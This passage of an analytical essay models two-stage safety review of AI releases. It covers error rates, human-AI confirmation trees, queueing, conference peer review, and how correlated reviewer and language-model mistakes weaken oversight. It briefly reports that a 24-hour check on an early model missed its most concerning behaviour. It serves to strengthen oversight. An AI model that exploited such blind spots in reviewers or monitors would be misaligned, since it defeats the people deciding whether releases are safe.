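Per hundred releases, this produces 0.35 false approvals and 2.2 false holds, compared with 0.25 and 4.75 if a senior reviewer read all hundred alone. The strict first reviewer halves the senior reviewer's work, and the decisions are better whenever the cost ratio is below about 26.5, because approval from such a strict reviewer is strong evidence that a release is acceptable. It multiplies the odds by 0.53 / 0.02 = 26.5, raising them from 19 to 1 to about 500 to 1. A senior reviewer's hold would lower the odds only to 26.5 to 1, and an organisation with a lower cost ratio would release the system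 anyway.

The first reviewer can also settle the clearest holds. In the earlier example, firm holds covered 40% of unsafe releases and 1% of acceptable ones. If those holds and the strict reviewer's approvals are final, the senior reviewer reads only the doubtful cases in between, which make up 58% of unsafe releases and 46% of acceptable ones, or about 47 releases per hundred. The false-approval rate is 0.02 + 0.58 × 0.05 = 0.049, and the false-hold rate is 0.01 + 0.46 × 0.05 = 0.033. Both are below the senior reviewer's own 0.05, even though the senior reviewer reads fewer than half the releases.

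Checking every approval still gives far fewer false approvals than checking doubtful cases, and it remains the better choice when the cost ratio is above about 55. Near that point, though, the advantage is small. At a cost ratio of 60, checking every approval lowers the weighted error total from 17.8 to 16.8 but takes 40 more senior reviews. These results depend on first reviewers knowing which of their judgments are clear.

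### Sending on disagreements

Disagreement between two first-stage reviewers is another sign that a release needs a senior reviewer, and it does not require anyone to judge their own confidence. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a version in which a person and an AI model judge each case independently. If they agree, their verdict stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. A person therefore backs every final decision, and the second person reads only the disputed cases.

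Suppose each person is right with probability *p*, the machine is right with probability *m*, and their errors are independent. The final decision is right if the first person and the machine are both right, or if exactly one of them is right and the second person agrees with that one:

accuracy = *pm* + *p*(1 − *m*)*p* + (1 − *p*)*mp*

The expected number of human judgments is 2 minus the chance that the first person and the machine agree:

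human judgments = 2 − [*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *m*)]

If everyone is right 80% of the time, the tree is right 89.6% of the time, as often as a majority of three people. The tree takes 1.32 human judgments per case. A majority vote takes 2.32, even if the organisation calls the third person only when the first two disagree.

Berger and colleagues then tested the tree on six existing datasets in which people and a machine had judged the same cases and the right answers were known. Two covered skin cancer, with about 150 dermatologists judging 100 images in each. One covered deepfake videos, one covered whether defendants would be rearrested, and two covered geopolitical forecasts. For every pair of people who had judged the same case, the researchers inserted the machine's verdict between the two human judgments and worked out what the tree would have decided, without running new groups.

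The tree was more accurate than a majority vote of three people in all six datasets, by 2.3 percentage points for rearrests and by 10.4 for one of the skin cancer sets. It used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. The researchers had set the machine's cut-off to make the tree as accurate as possible, which could have exaggerated its advantage, but the advantage remained when they chose the cut-off on some cases and tested it on others.

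The machine alone, however, was more accurate than the tree in every dataset. According to the formula, if people are right 80% of the time and errors are independent, the tree is more accurate than any machine that is right less than about 94% of the time. The real trees did worse than this because people and machines agreed more often than their accuracy alone would produce. When people and machines make nearly the same mistakes, the tree can't beat both the machine and the majority vote, however accurate the machine is. If the machine's errors are independent but it is less accurate than the average person, the tree does worse than the majority vote. The case for the tree is therefore strongest where an organisation wants a person behind each decision and has a machine that is about as accurate as its people but makes mistakes on different cases.

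The organisation can also use the machine's cut-off to balance the two kinds of error. A release would need both people's approval if the machine held everything, and only one person's if it approved everything. Cut-offs in between give intermediate results, which a fixed rule for two people cannot give.

In the running example, suppose an ordinary reviewer works beside a machine with the same error rates, and the senior reviewer settles disagreements. The two disagree on 32% of unsafe releases and 18% of acceptable ones, so the senior reviewer has fewer than 19 releases per hundred to read. The false-approval rate is 0.04 + 0.32 × 0.05 = 0.056, and the false-hold rate is 0.01 + 0.18 × 0.05 = 0.019. Both rates are lower than when a strict reviewer's holds go to the senior reviewer, and the senior reviewer reads well under half as many releases, although every release needs a second first-stage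 judgment. Shared errors damage this arrangement most directly, because most of the false approvals, 0.04 out of 0.056, are unsafe releases that both first-stage reviewers approved and that nobody else will look at.

### When the senior reviewer has to hurry

So far the senior reviewer has spent a full hour on each release. Suppose they have only 40 hours for every hundred submissions. If they check approvals, they have 86.5 releases to read and about 28 minutes for each.

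How much accuracy they lose depends on how sensitivity grows with time. A natural first assumption is that a reviewer collects separate pieces of noisy evidence at a steady rate and averages them. Averaging four times as many pieces halves the noise, so *d* grows with the square root of the time spent. *Differentiating between integration and non-integration strategies in perceptual decision making* reports that people who judge a stimulus for varying lengths of time often improve at this rate.

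The hurried senior reviewer has 46% of the usual time, and the square root of 0.46 is 0.68. Their *d* therefore falls from 3.29 to 2.24. If they keep their two error rates equal, both rise from 0.05 to about 0.13. For the two-stage review as a whole, this gives

false-approval rate = 0.20 × 0.13 = 0.026

false-hold rate = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.13 ≈ 0.22

When two ordinary reviewers each spend a full hour on a release and either can veto it, the false approval rate is 0.04 and the false hold rate is 0.19. Two-stage review had lower rates of both errors when the senior reviewer had enough time. When the senior reviewer's time is limited, two-stage review still has fewer false approvals but has more false holds, so it is the better choice only if a false approval is more than about 40 times as bad as a false hold.

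A hurried senior reviewer could keep a small lead by relaxing their cut-off. Holding 10% of acceptable releases instead of 13% would give combined rates of 0.034 and 0.19. With fewer than about 36 hours, the senior reviewer's *d* would be below the ordinary reviewer's 2.12, so even that lead would disappear and the organisation would be using its scarcest reviewer for work an ordinary reviewer could do.

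The senior reviewer could instead spend a full hour on each of 40 approved releases, chosen at random, and let the rest go out with only the first approval. The combined rates would be 0.11 and 0.12. Compared with spending 28 minutes on every approved release, this prevents about 9 false holds per hundred releases but adds 0.43 false approvals, so it is better only if a false approval is less than about 22 times as bad as a false hold.

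Better routing reduces errors more than either way of dividing the time. The table gives the combined error rates when the senior reviewer has a full hour for each release and when they have 40 hours in total. The rates are the same for the two routes that need fewer than 40 reviews, because each release still gets a full hour.

| What the senior reviewer reads | Senior reviews per 100 releases | False approvals / false holds, full hour each | False approvals / false holds, 40 hours in total |
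| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approvals | 86.5 | 0.01 / 0.145 | 0.026 / 0.22 |
| Holds | 13.5 | 0.24 / 0.005 | 0.24 / 0.005 |
| Holds from a strict first reviewer | 49.6 | 0.069 / 0.024 | 0.088 / 0.033 |
| Doubtful cases only | 46.6 | 0.049 / 0.033 | 0.057 / 0.039 |
| Disagreements between two first-stage reviewers | 18.7 | 0.056 / 0.019 | 0.056 / 0.019 |

If the senior reviewer has 40 hours, reading only the doubtful cases gives a lower weighted total than hurrying through every approval, for any cost ratio up to about 110. An organisation with a higher ratio still has a good reason to check every approval, but it should give the senior reviewer more time.

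### Two readers or twice the time

The same model helps settle whether two ordinary reviewers should both read every release or split the releases between them and spend two hours on each. Doubling the time multiplies *d* by the square root of 2, from 2.12 to 3.00. If the reviewer sets the cut-off so that *a* is 0.04, the same as for two reviewers with vetoes, *h* is about 0.105, compared with the pair's false-hold rate of 0.19. Splitting the releases would therefore prevent about 8 false holds per hundred releases without letting out more unsafe ones.

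Both arrangements use two hours of reviewer time per release, but the pair loses detail because each reviewer passes on only a yes or a no. If the two averaged their impressions and then applied a single cut-off, they would do exactly as well as one person with two hours.

The advantage of splitting the time between two reviewers depends on how much a second hour would improve a single reviewer's *d*. To match the pair on both errors, *d* has to rise by about 24%. Under the square-root rule it rises by 41%, but measured gains often level off sooner. In *Dynamic Integration of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making*, every participant's sensitivity rose with viewing time and approached a ceiling exponentially. If release reviewers follow a similar curve and reach 86% of their ceiling in the first hour, the second hour raises *d* by only about 14%. At a false-approval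 rate of 0.04, the single reviewer would then hold 25% of acceptable releases, more than the pair would.

The levelling-off does not help the hurried senior reviewer much. On the same curve, 28 minutes gives 70% of the full hour's sensitivity, compared with 68% under the square-root rule. Time pressure may also reduce accuracy beyond the effect of having less time. *Dynamic combination of sensory and reward information under time pressure* found that people under greater time pressure were less accurate even when they took the same time to respond. All these experiments used simple perceptual tasks, which are very different from reading a safety evaluation, so the curves show which assumptions matter but can't supply numbers for a real review.

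Extra time doesn't reduce errors that come from blind spots. A reviewer who has never heard of a certain way to misuse a model won't find it in a second hour, because more reading gives them no evidence of it. If all of the ordinary reviewer's false approvals were of this kind, splitting the releases between reviewers would leave *a* at 0.20, while having two reviewers with different blind spots read the same releases would still lower it to 0.04. If half were, a single reviewer could not get *a* much below 0.10 without holding releases that look safe.

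It's hard to tell which kind of error a reviewer makes just by observing them. A reviewer who improves with more time isn't necessarily weighing all the evidence. In *Differentiating between integration and non-integration strategies*, simulated observers who never add up evidence, including some who decide on a single snapshot, also did better with longer viewing, up to a plateau. An organisation could learn more by giving reviewers extra time on old releases whose problems are now known. If they still miss the same problems, a different reviewer would help more than a longer review.

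### Delay and queues

Sah and Stiglitz pointed out that reviewing in sequence adds calendar time, which can lower the value of a good project, for example when competitors are racing for the same patent. How many good projects have to wait depends on which decisions get a second review. If only rejections do, many good projects are approved after the first. In the running example, when approvals get a second review, all 81 acceptable releases that go out wait for both reviews. If the senior reviewer sees only the releases that a strict first reviewer holds, about 50 acceptable releases go out after one review.

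The wait for a second review can be much longer than the review itself. Suppose releases arrive at random and reviews vary widely in length. A standard result in queueing theory is that the average wait before a review starts is

load / (1 − load) × average length of a review

where load is the share of the reviewer's available time that reviews take up. At a load of 50% a release waits for the length of one review, at 80% for four, and at 95% for nineteen. More regular reviews shorten the queue. If every review took the same time, the waits would be half as long, but they would still climb steeply as the load approached 100%.

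A senior reviewer who has 100 hours for every hundred releases and checks approvals is busy 86.5% of that time, and the average release waits as long as 6.4 reviews take. If submissions rise by 10%, the reviewer is busy 95% of the time and the average wait triples to almost 20 reviews. Reading all hundred releases in parallel would keep the reviewer busy 100% of the time, and the queue would grow without limit. A reviewer who settles only disagreements is busy 19% of the time, and the average wait is about a quarter of one review. An organisation with a few launches a year has no steady queue, but launches planned for the same week can create one.

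One remedy is to spend less time on each case when the queue is long. *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* (Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun, 2013) analysed this choice for diagnostic services, where one more test makes a diagnosis more accurate but delays everyone who is waiting. People seem to make this choice badly. In the laboratory experiments of *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, participants stopped gathering information too early when the queue was short and kept going too long when it was long. Their diagnoses were less accurate and their congestion costs higher than under the best policy.

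This is an argument for fixing review lengths in advance and setting a rule for releases that the senior reviewer can't get to. The right rule depends on the cost ratio. After an ordinary reviewer approves a release, the odds that it is acceptable are 85.5 to 1. An organisation with a cost ratio below 85.5 would do better to let the release out without senior review than to hold it indefinitely. One with a higher cost ratio should hold it until the senior reviewer is free.

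### Two-phase review at a large conference

Academic conferences have used staged review on a large scale and published some of the results. AAAI, a major artificial intelligence conference, received 7,133 full papers for its 2021 meeting. Leyton-Brown, Mausam and colleagues, who ran the review process, describe it in *Matching Papers and Reviewers at Large Conferences* (2022). Two reviewers read each paper in the first phase. If both recommended rejection with enough confidence, the conference rejected the paper. All other papers went to a second phase, where at least two more reviewers read them.

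The first phase rejected 2,615 papers, or 37%. AAAI had previously given every paper three reviews, so rejecting these after two freed 2,615 reviews. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) puts a careful review at two hours, which would make the saving about 5,200 hours. AAAI used that time on the remaining papers. Leyton-Brown and colleagues showed why those papers needed the extra time by recalculating their scores from every possible set of three reviews. Near the acceptance line, a paper's average score could change by up to 2 points on a ten-point scale depending on which three reviewers it got.

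The same rule would save very little time in release review. If two ordinary reviewers read each release and the organisation stopped only those that both would hold, it would stop about 4 in 100, and the senior reviewer would still have to read the other 96. Early rejections can save time at a conference that accepts about a fifth of its papers, but an organisation that releases most of what it reviews can save much time only through early approvals, which are also where its worst mistakes happen.

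To find out how many good papers the first phase had wrongly rejected, the organisers would ideally have sent a random sample of the rejected papers to the second phase. They hadn't, so they used 231 papers that the conference had promoted whatever their scores, because a review was missing or the reviewers were not confident. Each of these papers eventually received at least four confident reviews, and the conference accepted 16 of them. The organisers drew pairs of reviews from each paper's full set and checked which pairs would have led to rejection in the first phase. From this they estimated that a paper rejected in the first phase would have had a 2.9% chance of acceptance if it had gone on to the second.

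Applied to 2,615 papers, that rate gives about 76 wrong rejections. It is a share of the rejected papers, so it differs from a false-hold rate, which is a share of the good ones. The conference accepted about 21% of its 7,133 submissions, or roughly 1,500, so 76 lost papers would mean a false-hold rate of around 5%.

The true figure may well be higher. Only 7% of the 231 promoted papers were accepted, a third of the overall rate, so they seem to have been weaker than the average submission. The estimate also rests on only 16 acceptances. The pair of reviews in each simulated rejection also counted towards the paper's final decision, which makes the simulated rejection and the final decision more likely to agree. Acceptance is also a noisy measure of quality. Arbuzov and colleagues recount two experiments at NeurIPS, another large AI conference, in which a second committee rejected about half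 the papers that the first had accepted.

Second-phase reviewers at AAAI appeared to be harsher. Among papers that reached the second phase, first-phase scores were on average 0.29 points higher than second-phase scores. Part of this gap would appear even if all reviewers applied the same standard, because papers that were lucky in their first two reviews moved on and then tended to score lower, while many unlucky papers had been rejected before they could score higher. In a simulation by Leyton-Brown and colleagues, this effect alone produced a gap of 0.18 points. An organisation that compares its first and second release reviewers should expect the second to look stricter for the same reason.

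The process had drawbacks that don't show up in the number of reviews. The organisers had to chase reviewers twice, and authors rejected in the first phase couldn't answer reviews they thought were wrong. But those authors did get two full reviews and an early decision, which let them submit elsewhere. NeurIPS had tried a quicker first stage in 2020, in which senior reviewers skimmed papers and rejected 11% without full reviews, but it dropped the practice after complaints.

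AAAI still used two phases for its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the first phase, each of 22,977 papers received one AI-written review in addition to at least two human ones. The AI reviews took less than a day to produce and cost under $1 per paper. They contained no score or recommendation, so the conference could not use them to detect disagreements the way the hybrid confirmation tree does. But a survey of participants suggests that the AI and human reviews identified different problems. Among reviewers and committee members who answered, 47% agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a person would have struggled to find, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. Biswas and colleagues caution that people chose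 whether to answer the survey.

Adding a first stage to screen cases doesn't always save as much reviewer time as expected. In 2012 two divisions of the US National Science Foundation began to ask for four-page preliminary proposals and invited full ones only from the best. About 75% went no further. Arbuzov and colleagues report that reviewers' workload fell by 26% in one division and 18% in the other, but it also fell by 24% in comparison programmes that had not made the change. The new first stage may therefore have saved little or nothing.

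Arbuzov and colleagues also simulated more ambitious designs for conferences, in which many readers rank short summaries and only the finalists get full reviews. The design that needed the least expert time used 2 hours per paper instead of 6 and accepted 63% of the papers that belonged in the top quarter, the same share as the current system. When they doubled the noise in every reader's judgment, the share fell to 56%. A design that used 3.4 expert hours per paper accepted 81%, or 75% with the extra noise. They recommended the 3.4-hour design because nobody has yet measured how well people judge papers from summaries. An organisation that cuts senior review to the minimum it estimates it needs takes the same risk, since it rarely knows its reviewers' error rates precisely.

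## Mistakes that reviewers share

Multiplying two reviewers' error rates gives the chance that both are wrong only if their mistakes are independent. In release review they rarely are, because some unsafe releases look safe to almost everyone. Reviewers also usually work from the same test results, so none of them can see a problem that the tests missed.

### Releases that are hard for everyone

Suppose half of all unsafe releases are easy to recognise and half are hard. An ordinary reviewer approves 5% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones, which averages to the usual 20%. Now suppose two ordinary reviewers judge each release without contact, and either can veto it. They both approve 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the easy releases and 0.35 × 0.35 = 12.25% of the hard ones. On average, they both approve 6.25% of unsafe releases, whereas multiplying their overall rates (0.20 × 0.20) gives only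 4%.

The second reviewer approves about 31% of the unsafe releases that the first reviewer approved, instead of 20%, even though neither reviewer influenced the other. This happens because seven of every eight unsafe releases that the first reviewer approves are hard cases.

More generally, let *q* be the chance that an ordinary reviewer approves a particular unsafe release. It varies from release to release, and its average is *a*. Two reviewers both approve that release with probability *q*², so their combined false-approval rate is

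average of *q*² = *a*² + variance of *q*

A variance is never negative, so the combined rate is at least *a*², and it equals *a*² only if every unsafe release is equally hard. In the example, *q* is always 0.15 above or below its average, so its variance is 0.15² = 0.0225 and the combined rate is 0.04 + 0.0225 = 0.0625.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee developed this argument in the 1980s for software. Engineers had hoped that if separate teams wrote the same program, the versions would fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee showed that even versions written by teams with no contact should fail together more often than independent versions would, because some inputs are harder to handle than others. Li and Hai prove the same inequality for a unanimous panel of any size. Seven ordinary reviewers with vetoes would approve one in 78,000 unsafe releases if their errors were independent, but about one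 in 3,100 if half of those releases are hard in the way described here.

If the two reviewers differ, the covariance of their chances of approval replaces the variance. Suppose the senior reviewer approves 1% of the easy releases and 9% of the hard ones, which averages to the usual 5%. Two-stage review then has a false-approval rate of 0.016 instead of 0.01.

When both reviewers must approve, shared mistakes on acceptable releases help instead. If both wrongly hold the same release, the organisation loses one good release, but if they wrongly hold different ones, it loses two. If two ordinary reviewers make exactly the same mistakes, the pair has the same error rates as one reviewer, 0.20 and 0.10, so the organisation gains nothing by paying the second.

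Some kinds of work vary more in difficulty than others. In *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026) had language models decide which papers belonged in a set of literature reviews. Accuracy differed more between literature reviews than between models. If release review is similar, changing the reviewer may matter less than reviewers' average error rates would suggest.

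### Dependence levels in nuclear safety

Analysts of nuclear power plants have long had to estimate how often a checker misses a worker's mistake. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, considered a worker and a checker with equal error rates. If the two are independent, the chance that both err is the square of that rate, but Swain and Guttmann called such independence "most unusual". In their method, the analyst chooses one of five levels of dependence, from zero to complete.

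Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that the handbook's five equations are versions of one formula. If the first person has made a mistake, the second person's error rate becomes

*a*₂ + *w*(1 − *a*₂)

where the weight *w* is 0 for zero dependence, 1/20 for low, 1/7 for moderate, 1/2 for high and 1 for complete dependence. At moderate dependence, the senior reviewer would approve 0.05 + 0.95/7 = 18.6% of the unsafe releases that the ordinary reviewer had approved. Multiplying by 0.20 gives a combined rate of 0.037.

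| Dependence | False-approval rate, ordinary then senior | False-approval rate, two ordinary with vetoes | Ratio between them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0.010 | 0.040 | 4.0 |
| Low | 0.020 | 0.048 | 2.5 |
| Moderate | 0.037 | 0.063 | 1.7 |
| High | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.1 |
| Complete | 0.200 | 0.200 | 1.0 |

Even low dependence between reviewers' mistakes doubles the false approvals of two-stage review, but adds only a fifth to those of two ordinary reviewers. The senior reviewer helps because they rarely make mistakes of their own, and the formula adds mistakes that have little to do with their skill. At high dependence, using a senior reviewer instead of a second ordinary one prevents only 0.075 false approvals per hundred releases, half as many as if their mistakes were independent.

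Swain and Guttmann advise analysts to assume more dependence when two tasks are close together in time and place, and when the people doing them are similar in status, training and responsibility. Analysts who are unsure between two levels should pick the higher. They should also be suspicious when a calculation gives a very low chance that both worker and checker fail. By these criteria, it would be hard to assign zero or low dependence to two members of the same safety team who read the same file in the same week.

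Yang and Park report that the handbook gave no documented basis for the weights and recommended revising them as data arrived, but analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park made a first attempt to estimate *w* from data on students who operated a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, their estimates ranged from 20% to 100%, all above the handbook's moderate level. But each estimate comes from only 12 to 16 runs, and every pair they list includes at least one run in which both actions failed, which pushes the estimates up. The same student also performed both actions, so the results provide little evidence about what happens when a second person performs one of them.

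The formula has another problem when applied to release review. At high dependence, it gives two-stage review a false-approval rate of 0.105, more than twice the senior reviewer's own rate. This is impossible if the senior reviewer still approves only 5% of unsafe releases overall, because the releases that both reviewers approve are among that 5%. Hard cases alone would not produce a rate of 0.105. The senior reviewer would have to become less accurate, perhaps by relying on the earlier approval.

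### A shared factor and the limit of large panels

Li and Hai add shared error to Sah and Stiglitz's screening model in a way that keeps each reviewer's error rates fixed. Reviewers again decide by comparing an overall impression with a cut-off, as in the earlier bell-curve model, but the impression now has two parts:

impression = √*ρ* × shared part + √(1 − *ρ*) × reviewer's own part

Both parts follow a standard normal distribution. The shared part is the same for everyone who reviews a given release, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two reviewers' impressions. When *ρ* is 0, reviewers make independent mistakes. As *ρ* approaches 1, a panel of any fixed size behaves like a single reviewer under any voting rule. The correlation can differ between acceptable and unsafe releases.

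A larger panel averages out the reviewers' own parts but can't reduce the shared part. Under majority rule, the false-approval rate therefore approaches a floor as the panel grows. The floor is the share of a bell curve that lies more than

*z*(1 − *a*) / √*ρ*

standard deviations below the average. For ordinary reviewers, *z*(1 − *a*) is 0.84. If *ρ* is 0.6, dividing by √0.6 gives 1.09, and the floor is 0.139. An unlimited number of ordinary reviewers would still approve 14% of unsafe releases, compared with 10.4% for a majority of just three independent ones. Other voting rules can trade one kind of error for the other, but Li and Hai prove that no rule based only on votes can bring the total cost to zero while both correlations are positive.

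The table shows how a correlation of 0.6 on both acceptable and unsafe releases would change the running example. The value comes from measurements of AI models, described below, because nobody seems to have measured this correlation for people who review releases.

| Structure | False approvals / false holds, independent | False approvals / false holds, *ρ* = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two-stage: ordinary, then senior | 0.01 / 0.145 | 0.034 / 0.126 |
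| Two ordinary in parallel, either can block | 0.04 / 0.19 | 0.099 / 0.161 |
| Majority of a very large ordinary panel | 0 / 0 | 0.139 / 0.049 |

Two-stage review now approves about a third as many unsafe releases as the ordinary pair, instead of a quarter. This is a much smaller loss than the handbook's formula gives at high dependence, because the senior reviewer still catches 95% of unsafe releases overall. Which calculation is more accurate depends on why the reviewers' mistakes coincide. The senior reviewer keeps most of their advantage if some releases are simply hard, but can lose nearly all of it by relying on the first reviewer's work.

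The case for having an ordinary reviewer check releases before the senior reviewer does is weaker when the two tend to make the same mistakes. At a correlation of 0.6, the break-even cost ratio rises from about 45 to about 91, because the ordinary reviewer catches fewer of the releases that the senior reviewer would miss.

Shared errors can also make a unanimous vote less reassuring. In Li and Hai's example, each member of a nine-person committee approves 75% of good cases and 25% of bad ones. If their mistakes are more strongly correlated on bad cases than on good ones, approval by all nine can be weaker evidence of quality than approval by eight. This is because good cases usually draw an objection or two, while a bad case that falls in a shared blind spot can get every vote. An organisation that suspects such a blind spot should be wary of treating unanimity as proof that a release is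 safe.

### How alike AI reviewers' mistakes are

Li and Hai measured these correlations in the 174,384 votes described earlier. Of the 28 language models, 20 were open-weight models from ten families (a family is a developer's line of related models) and eight came from commercial services. The four tasks covered 400 factual claims, 400 mathematical solutions, 357 programs and 400 answers to questions that invite a common misconception. Half of the solutions contained one planted arithmetic error, and 157 of the programs contained a planted bug that made them fail an official test. Each model voted on every item four times, three of those times with some randomness in its output, and had to answer only "approve" or "reject".

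Repeated runs of one model were close to useless as extra reviewers. Their median correlation was 1.00 and the mean was 0.84. A majority vote of three runs lowered the loss by only 0.001 on average. Open-weight models from different families did better, but their correlations still averaged 0.58 on good cases and 0.60 on bad ones. The middle 90% of these correlations ran from about 0.24 to 0.85. If reviewers are right 80% of the time, correlations in that range would leave between 21% and 90% of the error, even in a majority panel of unlimited size.

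Choosing models from different families did not clearly reduce shared mistakes. In the raw data, pairs from the same family had a lower average correlation on bad cases (0.48) than pairs from different families. After adjusting for task and ability, the researchers could not distinguish the two groups. Having different developers is therefore weak evidence that two models make different mistakes.

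Larger committees brought modest gains. Expanding the committee from 3 models to 25 lowered the loss by 11% to 21% on three of the tasks but raised it by about 3% on mathematics, where many of the smaller models were close to guessing.

Choosing the voting threshold based on the losses from errors accounted for most of the improvement over majority rule. Also accounting for shared errors changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases but reduced the loss only a little further, so many of those changes must have had little effect. Together, the two adjustments reduced the loss by about 20% in committees of different models and 2% in committees of repeated runs, which disagreed so rarely that changing the threshold seldom changed the decision. The statistical model that included correlations between errors also predicted losses on new items more accurately than the one without them.

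Asking models to check step by step before voting may make their mistakes less alike. Among eleven open-weight models, this lowered the average correlation on bad cases on all four tasks, but only the drops on factual claims and misconceptions were clear when the same pairs of models were compared. Among the eight commercial models, the correlations started high, at 0.90 on factual claims and 0.78 on misconceptions, and barely changed. Those estimates rest on few pairs, so a moderate improvement could have gone unnoticed.

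These results are good evidence that AI reviewers share many mistakes, but much weaker evidence of how large the problem is in release review. The items were short and had known answers, and every model saw the same text, whereas a release reviewer can ask for another test or spend a day on something odd. About half of the items were bad, compared with 5% of releases in the running example, and the commercial models ran without reasoning in the main experiment. The averages also leave out models that approved or rejected almost everything, because their correlations could not be estimated. A value of 0.6 is reasonable to try in a calculation, but an organisation shouldn't adopt it as an estimate for its own staff.

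### Giving the second reviewer different evidence

A shared source of evidence can produce the same mistake repeatedly. Swain and Guttmann describe a technician who calibrates three instruments with the same test equipment. They put the chance of setting up the equipment wrongly at 1%. If that happens, the first instrument will seem to need adjusting, and the technician will adjust it. When the second also seems wrong, they estimate that the technician will become suspicious and recheck the set-up 90% of the time. In the other 10% of cases, all three instruments end up wrong. The chance of all three being wrong is therefore 0.01 × 0.1, or one in a thousand, compared with one in a million if the three mistakes were independent and each had a 1% chance.

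Reviewers who rely on the same safety tests can miss the same problems. Anthropic's 24-hour check on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview missed the most concerning behaviour, which staff saw only once they were using the model. A second reviewer who read the results of that check would have had no more reason to object than the first, but one who ran different tests might have found a reason.

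The problem is worse when the second reviewer reads only the first reviewer's report. Swain and Guttmann compare a similar arrangement to a firm that prepares tax returns. If a customer brings in a false but believable record of expenses, the firm will never find the error by checking the arithmetic. If the customer and the firm each prepare a return, they can catch each other's arithmetic mistakes, but both returns will still use the false record.

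A rough calculation shows how quickly omissions undermine two-stage review. Suppose that in half of the unsafe releases that the ordinary reviewer approves, the report leaves out the dangerous finding, usually because the reviewer never made it. To the senior reviewer these look like acceptable releases, and they approve 95% of them. They approve the usual 5% of the rest. The combined false-approval rate is then

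0.20 × (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.10

This is ten times the rate under independence and close to the handbook's figure for high dependence, even though the senior reviewer was careful and deferred to no one. Their *a* of 0.05 holds only if they can see the evidence. Even if reports omit the problem in only a fifth of these cases, the combined rate is 0.046. Neither more time with the report nor a more skilled reader would help.

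The senior reviewer therefore needs the underlying material, such as full test transcripts, and preferably some ability to run their own tests. Outside evaluators need the same, but how much access they get varies. Senior reviewers may not have time to read everything. One compromise is to have them choose, before they see the summary, which parts of the raw record to read, so that their choice isn't shaped by what the first reviewer thought was important.

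### Different methods, training and employers

Reviewers with the same evidence can still find different problems if they look in different ways. In Swain and Guttmann's tax example, a person who checks a column of figures by adding it again in the same direction is likely to repeat a mistake. Adding it in the other direction is a better check, but a badly written 3 may still look like an 8. Waiting a day and starting again makes the second calculation almost independent of the first, but the same person will probably misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way.

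A sufficiently different method can do better than independence. Suppose the senior reviewer uses an approach that works best on the releases the ordinary reviewer finds hard. They approve 1% of those and 9% of the ones the ordinary reviewer finds easy. Their overall rate is still 5%, but the combined false-approval rate falls to

(0.05 × 0.09 + 0.35 × 0.01) / 2 = 0.004

compared with 0.016 when both found the same releases hard. An organisation might get some of this benefit by having one reviewer study the model's test results while another tries to break its safeguards. Whether the two methods really have opposite weaknesses is something it would have to test.

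Choosing reviewers with different training should help because people tend to look for the dangers they have learned about. A second specialist in cyberattacks may add less than a biologist, even if the biologist is less accurate on average. Choosing a reviewer from outside the company removes some shared pressures, such as bonuses that depend on the same launch date, and outsiders may not share the company's assumptions about what is normal. Swain and Guttmann note that rivalry between people can even make dependence negative, although they considered this rare in nuclear plants. But outsiders and insiders who studied at the same places and run the same standard tests can have the same blind spots, much as models from different families do.

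A second reviewer's independence can matter as much as their skill. By the handbook's formula, an ordinary second reviewer with zero dependence gives a false-approval rate of 0.040, nearly as low as the 0.037 for a senior reviewer at moderate dependence, though the ordinary reviewer would cause more false holds. An expert who sits beside the first reviewer therefore isn't automatically a safer choice than a competent person who reviews the raw evidence separately.

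### Estimating dependence

Agreement between reviewers is a poor measure of the errors they share. Huotala and colleagues found that language models' decisions about papers agreed with each other at 0.83, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The newer models agreed with the correct decisions at an average of only 0.365, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the agreement between models must be on wrong answers, but the 0.83 figure doesn't show how much, because reviewers who reject nearly everything will agree most of the time whether or not they make the same mistakes.

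An organisation needs cases with known answers, and it has to look at the unsafe ones separately. It could give both reviewers 100 unsafe releases, either old ones whose problems have since come to light or test cases with planted problems. An ordinary reviewer would approve about 20 of them. If the senior reviewer's mistakes were independent, they would approve about 1 of those 20. Suppose they approve 4. Yang and Park's method divides the excess over independence by the largest possible excess:

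*w* = (4 − 1) / (20 − 1) ≈ 0.16

This estimate is slightly above the handbook's moderate level. One approval more or fewer would change it by about 5 percentage points, so even 100 unsafe cases give only a rough answer. If 5% of submissions are unsafe, an organisation would need 2,000 real submissions to collect 100 unsafe cases, so planting cases is the only practical way to get an estimate soon.

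## How reviewers behave when they know others will check

A reviewer who knows that a colleague will check their approvals may start to approve more, either because they have deliberately lowered their standard or because they are trying less hard. Both raise the reviewer's *a*, but lowering the standard deliberately can improve the organisation's decisions, while trying less hard makes them worse.

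### A more lenient first reviewer

In their 1984 paper, Sah and Stiglitz also let reviewers choose how strict a cut-off to apply. If two equally able reviewers must both approve, they should generally use the same cut-off. In the case the paper solves in full, this cut-off is more lenient than the one reviewers should use when a single approval is enough. When both must approve, one reviewer's wrong hold is final, but the other may still catch a wrong approval. When one approval is enough, a wrong approval is final, so each reviewer should be stricter.

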